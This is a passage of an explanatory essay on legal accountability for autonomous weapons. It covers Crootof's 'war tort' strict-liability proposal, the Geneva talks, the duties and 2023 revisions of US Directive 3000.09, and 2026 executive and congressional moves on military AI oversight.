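Crootof agrees that states should pay, and cites the Hoover essay as an example of growing interest in state responsibility. States can control how their weapons are designed and used, and they have enough money to compensate victims. She also opposes extending war crimes to cover negligence, because fatal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal and prosecutions would look political.

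But Crootof does not think states will reliably pay under the present system. In domestic law, a tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. She proposes an international equivalent, the "war tort", meaning a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a state must answer even if nobody has committed a crime.

Crootof wants strict liability for autonomous weapons, which means that a state pays for the harm its weapon does however careful the state was. One reason is that victims could hardly ever prove which designer, programmer or commander had been careless. Another is that strict liability affects how often a state uses a weapon, as well as how carefully. The weapon in the bus example misidentifies 1 in 200 civilian vehicles in open country, so if it encounters 400 such vehicles, it will make two mistakes on average. Under a rule based on fault,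 a state that tested and deployed the weapon properly might pay for neither. Under strict liability it would expect to pay for both, and for more if it used the weapon more. Strict liability would also cover the accident caused by a hidden fault, provided the law treated the weapon's mistake as a violation even when every human had been careful. Crootof appears to assume that it would.

Crootof suggests a treaty that might set up a special tribunal. Independent officials could sue there on behalf of victims whose governments would not, and countries might also waive immunity in their own courts. Powerful states would still have to agree, but she thinks they might, because many of them already compensate civilians voluntarily. The United States, for example, paid about $32 million in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. She suspects that governments dislike the moral blame and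 would accept liability more readily if it did not brand them as criminals. The Flight 655 case only partly supports this. Washington was quick to offer money, but it also contested the court's jurisdiction and made sure that the settlement set no precedent. Governments may like voluntary payments because they can stop making them.

### Gradual norms and the Geneva talks

Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States and its allies to first develop good practice at home, share as much of it as secrecy allows, and let common standards emerge. They would not start with a treaty because they expected the states most likely to build autonomous weapons to stay out of a ban, and the technology to outpace any detailed rules. By 2017 they accepted that good regulation "might well require an eventual treaty regime", but only after a long period of informal discussion. Crootof sees a danger in waiting,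 since armies may settle into harmful practices before the law addresses them.

Governments have also been slow, discussing the weapons since 2013, mostly at meetings in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the parties to that convention endorsed guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The principle is not binding, and it does not settle whether a person must answer for each unlawful death or whether it is enough for the state to do so. Anderson and Waxman had warned that a hasty treaty would produce "sweeping generalities", but this principle is also a sweeping generality, even though it came from a slower, informal process.

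In November 2023 the parties asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an international instrument, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that governments in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. They gave experts two years to draw up the text but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The article also reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia has also resisted binding rules, much as Anderson and Waxman would have predicted. A nonbinding text could still set out what commanders should check before they launch a weapon, but it would not give the families of the dead a court in which to claim compensation.

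## What does US Directive 3000.09 add to the law?

Both pairs of scholars cite the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 to support their case. It adds detailed duties to design, test and approve weapons carefully, and to train the people who use them. Those duties produce records, which could help an investigator show what a commander knew before a launch. But the directive is internal policy, so it creates no new crime and gives victims no right to sue.

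### Duties before and during use

The directive's main rule is that the armed services must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can exercise this judgment before the launch, much as Schmitt and Thurnher argued, so a human does not have to approve each attack. Even senior officers have thought otherwise. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this "simply wrong".

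The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. American troops already had to obey the law of war, but the safety rules go further, since an operator can break one without violating international law.

The directive requires testers to try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The tests should show that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator for instructions. The services must certify the operators' training, and lawyers must review the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a similar weapons review, but the United States never ratified that treaty, so for American forces the duty comes from Pentagon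 policy.

Some weapons also need senior review, in which three top Pentagon officials must approve them before formal development and again before fielding, when units receive them for operational use. The weapon in the bus example, which hunts for enemy vehicles, would need both approvals. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

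An autonomous weapon that selects people as its targets therefore needs senior review unless someone waives the review. But a supervised system that defends a ship against aircraft, as Aegis does, would normally be exempt, even though the aircraft can have people inside, as Flight 655 did when an Aegis ship shot it down.

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can also become unclear in battle. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a specific formation of tanks. Because the operator has selected the group, the swarm counts as semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks and hit something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who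 approved the original target is responsible.

### How the text changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) remained in force, with small administrative changes, until January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the new version, called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. The main differences are these:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
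|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
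| Exempt supervised weapons | Local defence of crewed bases and vehicles, but never against human targets | Equipment targets only; now also networked defence from elsewhere, and defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No specific rule on repeating the review | New review if changes to algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take the weapon outside its approval |
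| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Artificial intelligence | No mention | Five ethical principles |
| Audit and explanation | "Traceable" feedback on the weapon's status | "Transparent" feedback, plus technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain |
| Emergency waiver | Could not remove the legal review | No such exception, though a separate clause still requires legal review |

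Some of the 2023 edits loosened the standard. The 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected, but the 2023 text requires only "sufficient confidence" that it will. The directive also now defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A weapon that mistakes 1 in 200 civilian vehicles for military ones might well meet that definition.

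Other edits tightened the directive. Before development, reviewers must now check that the design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they must check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it goes wrong, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings and use. After a first attack on a bus, the Pentagon should therefore be able to find and correct the fault.

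The ethical principles, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020, require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The first principle says that personnel must act with judgment and care and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. This includes software developers, whom Schmitt and Thurnher largely excused. But the principle is a standard of conduct and carries no penalty. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an "inadequate response" to concerns that included accountability.

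### What an investigator could prove

The hard cases in the bus example depended on what the commander knew about the weapon's performance in towns, and several clauses of the 2023 text would help an investigator find that out. One requires the services to set up training so that commanders as well as operators understand a weapon's limitations in realistic conditions. If the training materials gave the 1-in-10 error rate for towns, a commander who had taken the course could hardly claim not to have known it. That would help prove recklessness in a court that accepts it as enough.

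However, the duty to certify training covers operators but not commanders. The investigator might easily prove that the operator had learned about the weapon's weakness in towns, but struggle to prove that the commander who ordered the launch had.

The approval itself may be better evidence. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations around the world, must use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, training and approval. If the reviewers had approved our weapon only for open country, sending it to the edge of a town would breach that duty, whatever the commander believed. When the Pentagon decides that a weapon is exempt from senior review, it should also document that decision before development and again before fielding, so investigators could find out who made the decision.

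The audit clause would help them reconstruct what the weapon did. If the system learned from examples, perhaps nobody could explain why it chose one particular bus, but engineers could still examine the training data and test results, and see whether anyone had tried the system in towns. However, the Pentagon has to provide only an "appropriate" level of auditability, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Only "relevant personnel" need to be able to use it, and victims' lawyers get no access. The directive also doesn't expressly require anyone to record why the weapon selected each target.

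The same records could clear the commander. If senior officials approved the weapon for use near towns, and the commander was taught in training that it was reliable there, then launching it was probably reasonable. The testers, or the officials who accepted their results, would have made the mistake, and they would be unlikely to face a war crimes charge.

### Does anyone answer for a breach?

The directive does not define "appropriate", either for human judgment or for care, and the omission is deliberate. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon's environment. An anti-missile gun may have to fire within a second, while a weapon that searches for vehicles can wait for an operator. That is a sensible reason to give designers some latitude, but the lack of a fixed standard makes a breach hard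 to prove afterwards.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive one or both of the senior review approvals "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive also leaves undefined. Congress has since required, in Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, that the Secretary of Defense notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. This does not let Congress block a waiver, but the Pentagon cannot drop the duty by rewriting its policy, because the duty is in statute and also applies to any successor to the directive.

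Outsiders learn very little about the reviews. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about them, a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system". Victims would probably never find out whether a weapon that harmed them had gone through senior review.

The directive also sets no penalty for a breach, but American service members are subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. Article 92 of the code makes it an offence to violate a lawful general order or regulation, or to be derelict in one's duties. Prosecutors might struggle to treat the directive as such an order or regulation, because much of it is general guidance to organisations. Dereliction is a more promising charge, because ordinary negligence can be enough to convict.

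A court martial might therefore convict the careless commander of dereliction, even without a war crime, if prosecutors could show a duty to learn the weapon's limits. The directive would be useful evidence of that duty. But the army would have to be willing to prosecute, and a court martial generally could not try civilians such as the under secretaries and the manufacturer's engineers.

Laura Dickinson, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks the debate has paid too little attention to measures short of a trial. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), she argues that autonomous weapons split the decision to use force among many people, so often none of them has the intent a criminal court would require. She sees potential in "administrative accountability", the internal processes a military uses to investigate and correct its own conduct. Lawyers often dismiss these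 processes as inconsequential.

Directive 3000.09 suits administrative investigation, because an investigator can compare what people did with what the policy required, without having to prove a guilty mind. The investigator can also ask why test results never reached the commander, a failure that may not be a crime but is still worth correcting. The reprimands and removals from command after Kunduz show that this process can discipline people who are not prosecuted. They also show its weaknesses, since the military judged its own people and the penalties were light.

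### The 2026 memorandum and Congress

An administration can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update must fit the memorandum's general policy on military AI, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also testing systems rigorously and ensuring they are reliable, controllable and lawful. The update could therefore cut back the directive's reviews or make its tests more demanding.

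The memorandum's "Accountability" paragraph keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for not using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and for respecting Americans' civil liberties and privacy. These obligations do not include following the law of war. Another paragraph requires AI systems to comply with applicable laws, which would include the law of war, but it does not make commanders personally accountable.

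A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth to object to a hasty rewrite (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to more civilian deaths and more attacks by US weapons on friendly troops. An allied government might respond to such an incident by closing its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough to study these risks, and asked what safeguards would protect civilians and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to the problem. He asked six questions about preventing harm but none about who would be answerable for it.

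The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting much of the policy into statute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft of the annual defence authorisation act would require weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would need ways to supervise a weapon and stop it. The draft would also write the existing review process into law, so that a future administration could not abolish it by issuing a new directive.

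Two of the proposals deal directly with proof. One would require weapons to record the data and logic they use to select targets, which would fill the main gap in the present audit clause. The other would require the Pentagon to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If commanders could consult it, they would find it much harder to claim they did not know about a recorded fault. That would partly settle Human Rights Watch's doubt about when one robot's mistake puts a commander on notice about others.

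Good records depend on good testing, though, and the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon had proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. An expert whom Responsible Statecraft interviewed about the congressional proposals asked what "sanctions or penalties" military personnel would face for violating them. John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, objected to letting the president waive the rules and then report to Congress. He would prefer that Congress vote before the military uses such a system.

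In July, members of both parties introduced another bill to put human oversight into federal law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The Senate committee had finished its draft on 10 June, but on 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong safeguards in the final act.
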